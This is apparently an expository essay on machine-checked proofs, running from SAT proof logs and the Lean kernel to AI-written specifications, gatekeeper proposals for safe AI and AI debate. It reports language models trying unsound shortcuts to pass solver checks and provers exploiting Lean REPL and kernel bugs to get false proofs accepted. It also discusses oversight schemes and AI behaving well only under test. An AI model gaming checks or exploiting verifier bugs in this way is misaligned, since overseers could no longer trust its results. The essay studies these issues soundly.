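Heule, Kullmann and Marek used DRAT to settle a problem for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The question was whether we can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule and colleagues proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825.

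The formula has one variable for each number, and the variable is true if the number is red. Each triple adds two clauses, one requiring the triple to contain a red number and one requiring it to contain a blue number. A colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 takes a second to check. Proving that none exists up to 7,825 took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores.

Most of that time went into dividing the problem. A heuristic tried out possible values for the variables, estimated how much each would simplify the formula, and split the problem on the most promising variable. This produced a million cases. The program split each of these again, and a conflict-driven solver worked through the resulting billions. The team estimated that the job would take 300,000 hours with the standard heuristic. Heule tuned the heuristic's constants by hand and cut the time by almost nine-tenths.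 Heule and colleagues call these constants "magic", and the proof doesn't depend on why they work.

The resulting logs came to almost 200 terabytes, and checking them took about 16,000 processor hours. Another log proved that the million cases cover every possibility. The logs were too large to share, so the team published 68 gigabytes of data describing the cases. Anyone can use the data to regenerate the logs in about 13,000 processor hours and then check them.

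The logs can't show that the formula expresses the question about triples. For that, readers have to trust the 19-line C program that generated the formula.

The computation also showed part of the reason 7,825 is the limit. If 2,520 is red, every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 makes 5,180 and 5,865 red, and 625 and 7,800 blue. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. The reason those four colours are forced is hard to extract from the million cases.

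### Checkers that are themselves proved correct

The program that checked these logs could also contain a bug. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes checking the same theorem again with a program that its developers had proved correct.

Such checkers are easier to verify if they have less to do. A DRAT line gives a new clause but doesn't list the earlier clauses that produce the conflict, so the checker has to search for them. In the second check, an untrusted program did this search in advance and recorded the results in a longer log, which the verified checker only had to follow. If the untrusted program lists the wrong clauses, the verified checker rejects the log.

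This extra assurance took a lot of computation and storage. Solving the problem again took 508 processor days, adding the details took 871, and the verified check took 2,608. The log grew from 175 to 389 terabytes. The paper's claim to have verified the theorem is still conditional on the formula encoding it correctly.

The annual SAT Competition, in which solvers compete on hundreds of formulas, has made this kind of checking routine. Its contests on unsatisfiable formulas began requiring proofs in 2013, according to the competition's *Certified UNSAT* page. The 2026 rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* require certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers in the main contest. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists a choice of three verified checking systems. Solvers had 5,000 seconds per problem and checkers had 45,000,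 and a problem counted as unsolved if the checker ran out of time.

According to Codel and colleagues, checking a proof now takes roughly as long as solving the problem, though logs with the extra details are much faster to check. Checking can still slow down a large parallel solver. In 2026, the research group SAtRes entered two versions of its solver Mallob in competition, one of which checked its proofs as it ran. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by SAtRes, reports that this version performed much worse but gave extremely high confidence in its answers.

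### Solvers written by language models

It matters much less who writes the solver if only the checker has to be right. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which language models rewrote whole solvers, starting from five entries in the 2024 competition. In each of 70 rounds, one Claude model planned changes and another edited the code.

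Every new version had to compile, pass 115 simple tests, and then solve a larger set of problems with known answers. A program checked the assignment for each "satisfiable" answer, and a separate checker verified the DRAT proof for each "unsatisfiable" one. Only versions that passed went on to a speed test on the 400 problems from the 2024 competition, and the results guided the next round.

The models tried unsound shortcuts. In an early trial without the team's written rules, 7 of 20 rounds failed. Some changes made the solver guess that a formula was satisfiable and stop early, and others weakened its proofs. In the main run, 11 versions crashed on some problems and 4 gave answers or proofs that failed the checks.

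The three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400 problems from the 2025 competition, which the models had not used during development. The competition's winner solved 334 on the same machines. That winner was also made by using language models to improve an existing solver, as Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) point out in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, though Yu and colleagues present their result as a victory over solvers designed by people.

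A solver that passes these tests may still be wrong about the next formula, so a user who wants to be sure of the answer has to check its proof too.

Green and colleagues relied on checking much more heavily. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, write solvers from scratch for 189 families of formulas. Each solver had to work on only one family. One solver recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and refutes them by counting more rooks than rows. A solver cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half to produce.

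The team compared each specialist with whichever of four competition winners did best on the same problem family, using a score that rewards speed and penalises unsolved problems. The specialists scored 12 times better on average, but only 5 times better once the score included checking time. On one family, the specialist scored 917 times better without checking time but worse than the competition winner with it, because its proofs were quick to write but slow to check. A solver built from more than a hundred early specialists won the SAT track of the 2026 competition.

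The team also ran the specialists on families they weren't written for. The checkers rejected results in seven combinations of solver and family. In six, the answers were right, but dpr-trim, an untrusted program that adds details to the logs, had a bug. The bug affected completeness but not soundness. In the seventh, the solver read the formula in 64-kilobyte blocks and dropped any minus sign that fell exactly between two blocks, so it was solving a different formula. The checker caught the mistake because it used the original formula.

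Writing a solver that proves its answers may be harder for a language model than writing one that gets them right. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write an SMT solver, which handles formulas about equality and functions as well as true and false. It solved 7,468 test problems, compared with 7,500 for the established solver z3. But when the solver had to produce Lean proofs that formulas were unsatisfiable, Lean certified only 285 of 4,169. The researchers found no wrong proofs, and most attempts failed because Lean's automation stopped without finishing or ran out of time. For the uncertified answers, a user still has to trust code that was written by Claude and that the researchers only glanced at.

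### Lean's kernel and the layer above it

DRAT is too limited for most mathematics, which deals with infinite sets, functions and geometry. Lean can express nearly all of it. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A small program called the kernel checks that each object has its claimed type.

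People rarely write these objects themselves. They write commands called tactics, for example to start a proof by induction or simplify an equation, and a large body of software turns the tactics into complete proof objects. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, nobody needs to trust this software, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof the software produces.

A search for a Lean proof has the same structure as a search for a winning strategy in a game. At each step, the prover needs only one tactic that works. If the tactic splits the goal into several smaller goals, the prover has to prove all of them, just as a game solver has to answer every possible reply by the opponent.

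### Neural networks that choose the steps

Researchers used neural networks to guide proof searches long before AI systems wrote whole Lean proofs. *Deep Network Guided Proof Search* (Loos, Irving and colleagues, 2017) added a network to E, a prover that repeatedly picks a clause and derives its consequences. The network estimated which clause would be useful. A large library contained theorems with no automatic proof, and the guided prover proved 7.36 per cent of them. But E could take hundreds or thousands of steps in the time the network needed to assess one clause, so Loos and colleagues used the network only for the first part of each search and finished with fast, simple rules.

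*Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2019) adapted AlphaZero's combination of policy, value and Monte Carlo tree search to another prover.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, applied this approach to Lean on a much larger scale. Its network proposes tactics for the remaining goals and estimates how much of the proof is left. The tree search uses this estimate to choose where to search next. Lean runs each tactic and returns the new goals. If the search finishes a proof, the network learns from it and guides later searches better.

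This training needed far more formal problems than people had written, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm in training because the network can learn from proving or disproving a statement that doesn't match the original problem.

People translated the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by hand, since a wrong translation would have meant solving the wrong problem. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest, and another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal level. Contestants have nine hours over two days, while AlphaProof needed up to three days for a single problem. During that time, it practised on variations of the problem, much as the Killall-Go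 solver retrained its network on positions from its current proof.

By late 2026, AI systems were solving some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and their proofs often came with versions that a computer could check. With these versions, readers don't have to check each step themselves, but they still have to decide whether the proof establishes what they wanted to know.

### What the theorem says

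A formal statement can differ from the intended one in ways that are easy to overlook. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. The kernel will accept theorems that depend on this, even if the person who wrote the statement didn't have it in mind.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that their solutions can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. The official wording of the Millennium Prize problem allows such a force, so the proof solved it, but it didn't show whether a fluid can blow up without one. On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily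 AI-assisted proof that it can, which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

Roughly, the September theorem is that some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a blow-up. The November theorem is that some smooth starting flow leads to a blow-up even with zero force. Since a force of zero is smooth, the November theorem implies the September one, but not the reverse. A kernel could correctly accept both proofs, and someone who saw only "Navier–Stokes blow-up: verified" wouldn't know which theorem had been proved.

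The problem can also lie in the definitions behind a statement. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents translated a proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean. It warns that a theorem can pass Lean's checks even if it assumes its own conclusion, relies on a definition that contains unproved steps, or proves existence only in a trivial case. The project therefore combined automatic checks with a mathematical review of what the statements meant.

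One automatic check covered axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms. Lean also lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which adds an axiom that can prove anything. In April 2026 the project found that an important result depended on a proof missing in this way. It then added a test that fails if a theorem relies on an unexpected axiom, even indirectly.

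The Riemann hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and the Lean version of its AI-assisted proof, from November 2026, received unusually close scrutiny. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) collects the evidence. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, compared the theorem with a separate statement that used only Mathlib's definitions, so readers who trust those definitions don't need to inspect the ones in the archive. Several independent checkers also accepted the exported proof. In a separate audit, Rubinstein found only three axioms and ran an independent kernel called nanoda on 1,484,729 declarations without an error.

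The title of *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* refers to a property in the archive that is true of everything. If the final theorem claimed only that something had this property, it would be trivial. If the property appears only in intermediate steps, it can't make the theorem false, because the kernel has checked that the conclusion follows. A critique of the archive also discussed a rejection by Comparator, the tool used to compare the statements, under a different version of Lean. The paper points out that a rejection could mean that the proof is wrong, but it could also come from incompatible software or a lack of memory. The critique did not establish which of these was the cause.

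People may enlarge the trusted part of a proof checker to make it faster. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices takes at least 23 multiplications when all arithmetic is modulo 2. Its main proof uses a Lean command called native_decide, which runs a compiled program and accepts the result without a kernel check. This is 100 to 1,000 times as fast as using the kernel, but readers must also trust the compiler and the compiled program. In a deliberate test, an outdated compiled program let Lean accept a proof of False, a statement that is false by definition and from which any other statement follows.

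To guard against this, the project reran about 1 per cent of the calculations by a different method. Like the spot checks of the checkers proof, this sample would most likely miss a single wrong result. The project also produced a proof that uses only the kernel.

### False proofs that passed

Other software often sits between a prover and the kernel, and a prover can exploit bugs in that software without anyone intending it to. *LeanTree* (2025) describes a prover that worked through the Lean REPL, a program that lets other software run Lean one step at a time. The REPL did not send every step to the kernel. Because the prover was searching for anything the REPL would accept, it found 12 incorrect proofs that passed on a standard set of problems. An update in April 2025 fixed this, and the project confirmed all its final proofs with Lean directly.

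A similar gap affects a fast verification tool described in *AXLE* (2026). Lean lets programs add a declaration with kernel checking turned off, and the tool accepts a proof of False added this way. The tool is meant for users who aren't trying to cheat. For anyone else, *AXLE* recommends a stricter program that starts with a clean copy of Lean and sends every declaration through the kernel again.

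Neither remedy helps if the kernel itself is wrong, and two such faults became known within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already do worse. Checking the proof separately with Comparator would have prevented the attack.

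The second fault was more serious. On July 25 a repository appeared with a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, you eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the disproof. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a bug in the kernel.

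Lean's kernel failed to check some parts of certain nested definitions. Lean's normal interface would have caught the mistake, but a program could bypass it by sending a definition straight to the kernel. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), which announces the fix, says the bug worked even against Comparator. Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, stressed in his *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* that the fault was in the implementation, not in Lean's logic.

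Nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, had built a proof that exploited both. Two independently written checkers are unlikely to share a mistake by accident, but someone who can study both can look for a mistake in each and combine them. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug when the disproof became known, but the repository had accepted it using a week-old version of Nanoda. A second checker still makes an attack harder, especially if the attacker doesn't know which version a reader will use.

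*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz episode, notes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants as well as Lean. They are rare, and for decades most users had no reason to look for them, but AI systems can look constantly. "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," de Moura commented, and he predicted more cases. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three further faults that OpenAI had found by having AI systems attack Lean. An OpenAI agent used one of them to produce two different proofs of False, according to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026).

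That paper lists three ways to reduce the need to trust a kernel: check proofs with an independent program, keep the kernel small enough for people to inspect, or prove the kernel correct. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, has begun the third by writing a second Lean kernel in Lean and proving parts of it correct. The work exposed a soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

Even a flawless kernel would only show that a theorem follows from Lean's logic. That logic is slightly stronger than the set theory that most mathematicians accept as a foundation, and few of them doubt it. Some theorems must be true as long as the logic is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself. Suppose Lean proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but some even number was a counterexample. A finite calculation would confirm the counterexample, so Lean could prove that too, contradicting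 the first proof. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so that assumption has to come from outside Lean.

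## Verified software and proposals to certify what AI systems do

Proof checkers like Lean can also check proofs about programs. Formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification, has historically taken years of expert work. For example, verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

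### What the library proofs establish

The project started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that each pass an input to part of a library. A testing tool runs them on huge numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. The 123 libraries already had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software.

Claude's proofs cover 239 of these test programs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The theorem for each program is roughly this:

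*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code, and the program stops if the condition is false. There are more than 2^500,000,000 inputs of this size, so testing could never cover them all.

The theorem applies to a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V processors and run with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives their total length as about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions.

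The proofs are about compiled instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But the theorem doesn't cover the same library compiled for a laptop's x86 processor, because that is a different program. x86 is much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof that covers a complete x86 Linux program of a common kind.

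Some of the theorems also apply only to repaired code, so they don't cover older versions that a user might install. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

The theorem also leaves out most of what a library is supposed to do. For example, a password checker that accepts every password is wrong, but it never crashes. If a fuzz test compresses its input, decompresses it and asserts that nothing has changed, the theorem covers that too, but only because somebody wrote the assertion. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses faults that break the implicit rules for how software should work. Automated tools rarely detect these faults because nothing visibly fails.

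The project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into specifications, so Claude did not have to decide what to prove. A reviewer still has to check that conversion and the models of RISC-V and Linux. EconoTimes doesn't mention any human review of the converted specifications, though there may have been one. It reports that Anthropic is publishing selected proofs, specifications and trusted components, and has invited others to verify them.

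Other proofs show more than the absence of crashes. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its format. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced proofs about the code behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and other agents then worked on the proofs without supervision. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The results include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages.

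The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that readers have to trust. The trusted part is about 1/250 the length of the proofs, but it would still fill more than 500 pages at 50 lines a page.

### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. In rare cases, a kernel bug like those of July 2026 can let an invalid proof through. But the checker can't verify that the specification matches what the user wanted. If a specification requires only that a program return a number, nearly any program will satisfy it.

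Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate the problem with a program that looks for a number in a sorted list. It should return the first position where the number occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is missing. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, the right answer is 1. The specification can go wrong in several ways:

- It requires only that the list has a 20 at the returned position. This is too weak, because it also accepts 3.
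- It doesn't allow the answer −1. This is too strong, because a correct program fails whenever the number is missing.
- It assumes that no number appears twice. A program could then pass the check and still be wrong on this list.

To measure how often this happens, Agarwal and colleagues gave AI agents 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and asked them to write only the specifications. They ran each specification on the site's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex did so for 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1 per cent.

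Many of these failures were not due to the difficulty of the problem. The team looked at 187 problems that had a single right output for each input and for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model wrote a correct program for 153 of them. It was also unreliable at reviewing its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 that were demonstrably wrong.

Contest problems come with a precise description, and the agents in that study did not see a finished program. In practice, a model often has to write a specification for code that already exists and may be wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 903 incorrect C programs. Each model saw the problem description and the program but was not told that the program was wrong. A good specification would make the program fail verification.

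| Outcome for the 903 wrong programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful specification, program rejected | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong specification, program rejected anyway | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Specification copied the bug, program accepted | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Specification too weak, program accepted | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Valid specification that the tests could not classify | 303 | 82 | 116 |
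| Specification with invalid syntax | 176 | 413 | 390 |

The tests confirmed that the specification was faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. This may understate how well GPT-5.5 did, because its specifications were often too complex for the tests to classify. The models also ran with their reasoning mode off. The verifier accepted between 4 and 9 per cent of the wrong programs, more often because the specification contained the same bug than because it was too weak.

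One of the team's correct programs shows how copying a program's formula into its specification makes the proof easier. The problem is to find the size, after n steps, of a diamond of cells that grows at each step. The program uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it put the same formula in the specification, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the problem, it defined the diamond step by step, which was closer to what the user had asked for, but the verifier couldn't prove that the program matched this definition. A copied specification would have passed just as easily if the program's formula had been wrong.

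One remedy is to test the specification before relying on it. *Intent Formalization*, a 2026 paper by Lahiri, proposes checking specifications against examples of right and wrong behaviour, which can be done before anyone writes the program. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) tested a version of this on 110 programs. After Claude Opus 4.5 had produced a verified solution, the system added deliberately false claims about particular outputs. If the verifier accepted one, the model had to try again. When the researchers compared the results with expert solutions, they found flaws in edge cases in only 4 of the 110. However, the tests help only with mistakes that their writer thought of.

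Specifications can fall short even when specialists write the proofs. In October 2025, the company Succinct announced a project with Nethermind to use Lean to verify all the core components of the SP1 Hypercube system. Gunton later examined the verification and found that it established strong security properties for certain parts. It also had known limitations, as well as gaps that nobody had noticed at the time.

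An AI system that translates a program into Lean can introduce another gap, because the proof is then about the translation, not the original program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software toolkit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but say a run like this doesn't show that the code is correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the studies of AI-written specifications support their caution.

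### From programs to AI behaviour

Some researchers want to demand proofs from AI systems before letting them act. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the fact that proofs are much easier to check than to find. They compare finding a proof to AlphaZero's search for good moves, whereas a program of only 300 lines of Python can check proofs in MetaMath, a proof system that can express all of mainstream mathematics. Overseers could therefore use proofs from an AI that is far more intelligent than they are and completely untrustworthy.

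Under their proposal, people would write the specification with AI help, and untrusted AI systems would write code and prove that it meets the specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and act only if it is valid. Graphics processors would run only certified programs, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would need a proof before operating. Other researchers call this type of checkpoint a gatekeeper.

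Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify, so they don't expect the certified programs to be neural networks. They hope AI will instead extract what networks have learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They acknowledge that this is controversial, and the most capable AI systems are still neural networks.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces auditable evidence that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification. This evidence may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

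They argue that testing alone can't provide such assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI might also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

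### A controller for a water tank

A simple water tank shows how the three parts fit together. The safety specification is that the water level must stay between 1 and 9 metres. In the world model, each minute a pump raises the level by u metres, where u is from 0 to 1, and people draw off enough water to lower it by 0.2 to 0.6 metres. An untrusted AI proposes a value of u every minute, perhaps choosing it to save electricity.

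If the level is now h, the gatekeeper accepts the proposal only if both of these hold:

h + u − 0.6 ≥ 1

h + u − 0.2 ≤ 9

The first condition covers the highest possible demand and the second covers the lowest. If the proposal fails either one, a backup controller takes over for that minute. It sets u to 0.6 if the level is below 5 metres and to 0.2 otherwise.

Suppose the level is 8.5 and the AI proposes 0.8. The level could reach 9.1, so the gatekeeper rejects the proposal. The backup sets u to 0.2, which leaves the level between 8.1 and 8.5.

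To prove that the tank is safe, we need only show that no single step can take the level out of the range. The two conditions prevent an accepted proposal from doing this. When the backup acts, a level between 1 and 5 stays the same or rises by at most 0.4, and a level between 5 and 9 stays the same or falls by at most 0.4. Every step that starts in the range therefore ends in it, so the level stays there forever.

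| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| If the level starts between 1 and 9, it stays there at every reading, whatever the AI proposes | Proved within the model |
| Demand is always between 0.2 and 0.6 | Assumed |
| The sensor is accurate and the pump obeys the gatekeeper | Assumed |
| The tank and pipes don't leak or break | Assumed |
| Levels from 1 to 9 metres are safe for everyone who depends on the tank | Assumed |

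The AI is outside the trusted part, and the gatekeeper only has to do some arithmetic. For a power grid or an aircraft, finding a region that the system can never leave may be extremely hard. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests training neural networks to find such certificates, because checking one takes much less computation than finding it. The document also describes systems that, like the tank, combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller.

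### Can anyone model people, or define harm?

A tank is easy to model, but Tegmark and Omohundro also want AI systems for biochemical design to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. This would require a model that predicts what a new molecule or virus does in the human body, and nobody has one. They compare their plan to drug approval, where a company has to prove to regulators that its product is safe. But drug companies do this with trials on people because they can't calculate the effects in advance. An AI that gives advice poses an even harder problem, since the consequences depend on what its readers believe and do.

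Proponents can reply that a gatekeeper may enforce a simpler rule. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that secure hardware could check cryptographic signatures, so a DNA synthesis machine could reject any order that an authorised biologist had not signed. Checking a signature requires no model of the body. But the proof would then show only that the machine follows the rule, and safety would depend on the biologist's judgment.

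Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using a world model that exaggerates what could happen, so that the proof holds even if the model isn't exact. This works if the remaining uncertainty is small compared with what the system can control. Suppose the tank's designers allow for demand of up to 1.5 metres a minute. When the level is at 1, the pump would have to supply 1.5 but can supply only 1, so no controller can guarantee safety. Similarly, if a model included every way people could respond to advice, hardly any useful advice would pass.

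The safety specification is a separate difficulty, because "never cause harm" is not a mathematical statement and even a perfect model of the world wouldn't make it one. A person may reasonably accept a painful operation, and a decision that helps one group may hurt another. In the studies of AI-written specifications, models often failed to formalise contest problems that had exact descriptions, which suggests that people could easily get a safety specification wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to help people write the specifications, but if people can't fully check that help, they also have to trust the AI.

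Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. They point to existing theoretical definitions and suggest defining harm separately for each application or using several specifications at once. Ammann proposes limiting how much an action may raise the probability of a bad outcome compared with doing nothing, and wants the people affected to deliberate about acceptable risks. Tegmark and Omohundro would put off requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with problems that are easier to state, such as preventing anyone from accessing a computer without valid credentials. This is a sensible place to start, but it leaves the problem of formalising harm and causation unsolved.

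### Where the model is wrong

Tegmark and Omohundro write that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible". This is true only of what is impossible in the real world, but a proof shows what is impossible in a model. Suppose the tank's level is 1.5 metres when a pipe bursts. Over the next minute the tank loses 1.5 metres and the backup adds 0.6, which leaves the level at 0.6 metres, well below the limit. The tank is no longer safe, even though the proof contains no mistake.

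A capable AI could also cause such a failure without breaking any rule. Suppose it switches the pump between 0 and 1 every minute while the tank is half full. The gatekeeper accepts every proposal, but the pressure surges could eventually burst a pipe. The proof does not cover this because its model does not include the pipes. An AI that searches for ways to achieve a goal may find such gaps even if nobody wants it to. A well-known example in computer hardware is Rowhammer, where a program repeatedly accesses rows of memory to flip bits in neighbouring rows that it is not allowed to write to. A proof about software does not rule this out if it assumes that memory keeps its contents.

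Proponents reply that every kind of assurance depends on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testing relies on future inputs resembling the tested ones, and they expect powerful AI itself to create unprecedented situations. In a world model, the assumptions are at least explicit, so people can examine them one at a time. Ammann also wants monitors that compare new observations with the model while the system runs. If the tank's pipe bursts when the level is 5, the next reading is 3.7, which is impossible in the model. The monitor can then raise the alarm while there is still plenty of water, though an alarm would come too late if the first surprising event were itself the catastrophe.

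HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, put verified components, including seL4, into vehicles and had security experts try to break in. Ammann reports that the components held up under sustained attack, even in a helicopter with people on board. This suggests that a good model of a computer, whose behaviour engineers designed, can leave attackers little to exploit. The result doesn't show how well a model of a society or a human body would hold up.

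### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, now directs it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

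In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved the £18 million set aside for it into software tools for modelling and verification. Ammann gives two reasons in the revised plan of May 2026: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) explained the change by noting that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on the internet, while AI gives more people the ability to attack them. It also expected work on information technology to give faster feedback.

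The tools are supposed to let many AI agents write and check proofs in parallel, and to help people inspect the specifications. ARIA also wants a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes and neural networks. It hopes to later work on applications such as energy grids, transport and medical devices.

The revised plan describes at length what the programme will build, but it doesn't describe any finished system that carries such a guarantee. In May 2026 the tooling work was fully funded, while ARIA still had money to allocate for applications. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites further proposals and expects to fund a small number of them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

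For now, ARIA is focusing on checking what AI systems produce, an area where Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have large-scale results. According to Ammann, the approach assumes that AI agents can speed up verification without anyone trusting them blindly, but how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. As AI systems write more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and check for themselves.

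## Debate: two untrusted models choose what a judge examines

The gatekeeper for the water tank works because we can define a safe water level. Nobody can write a similar definition for most of the questions people want AI to answer, such as whether a contract protects a client or whether a research plan is sound. A person then has to make the final check, but a capable model can produce far more than anyone has time to read. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI models to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Each model has an incentive to show the judge the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge may only have to decide that one point.

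### The rules of the game

Both models see a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then the judge picks a winner. One model's gain is the other's loss. The models learn from the verdicts in many debates. After training, a model can answer questions without a debate.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. If Alice drops Alaska and suggests Hawaii instead, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat her first answer.

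A debate is a game tree in which the moves are statements and the judge scores the leaves. The full case for an answer is the whole tree, with every point and counterpoint, but the judge sees only one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but can watch two copies play out the game and count the score.

Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. "AI safety via debate" calls this its central claim and says that experiments have to show where it is true.

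### One wrong count among 1,024 numbers

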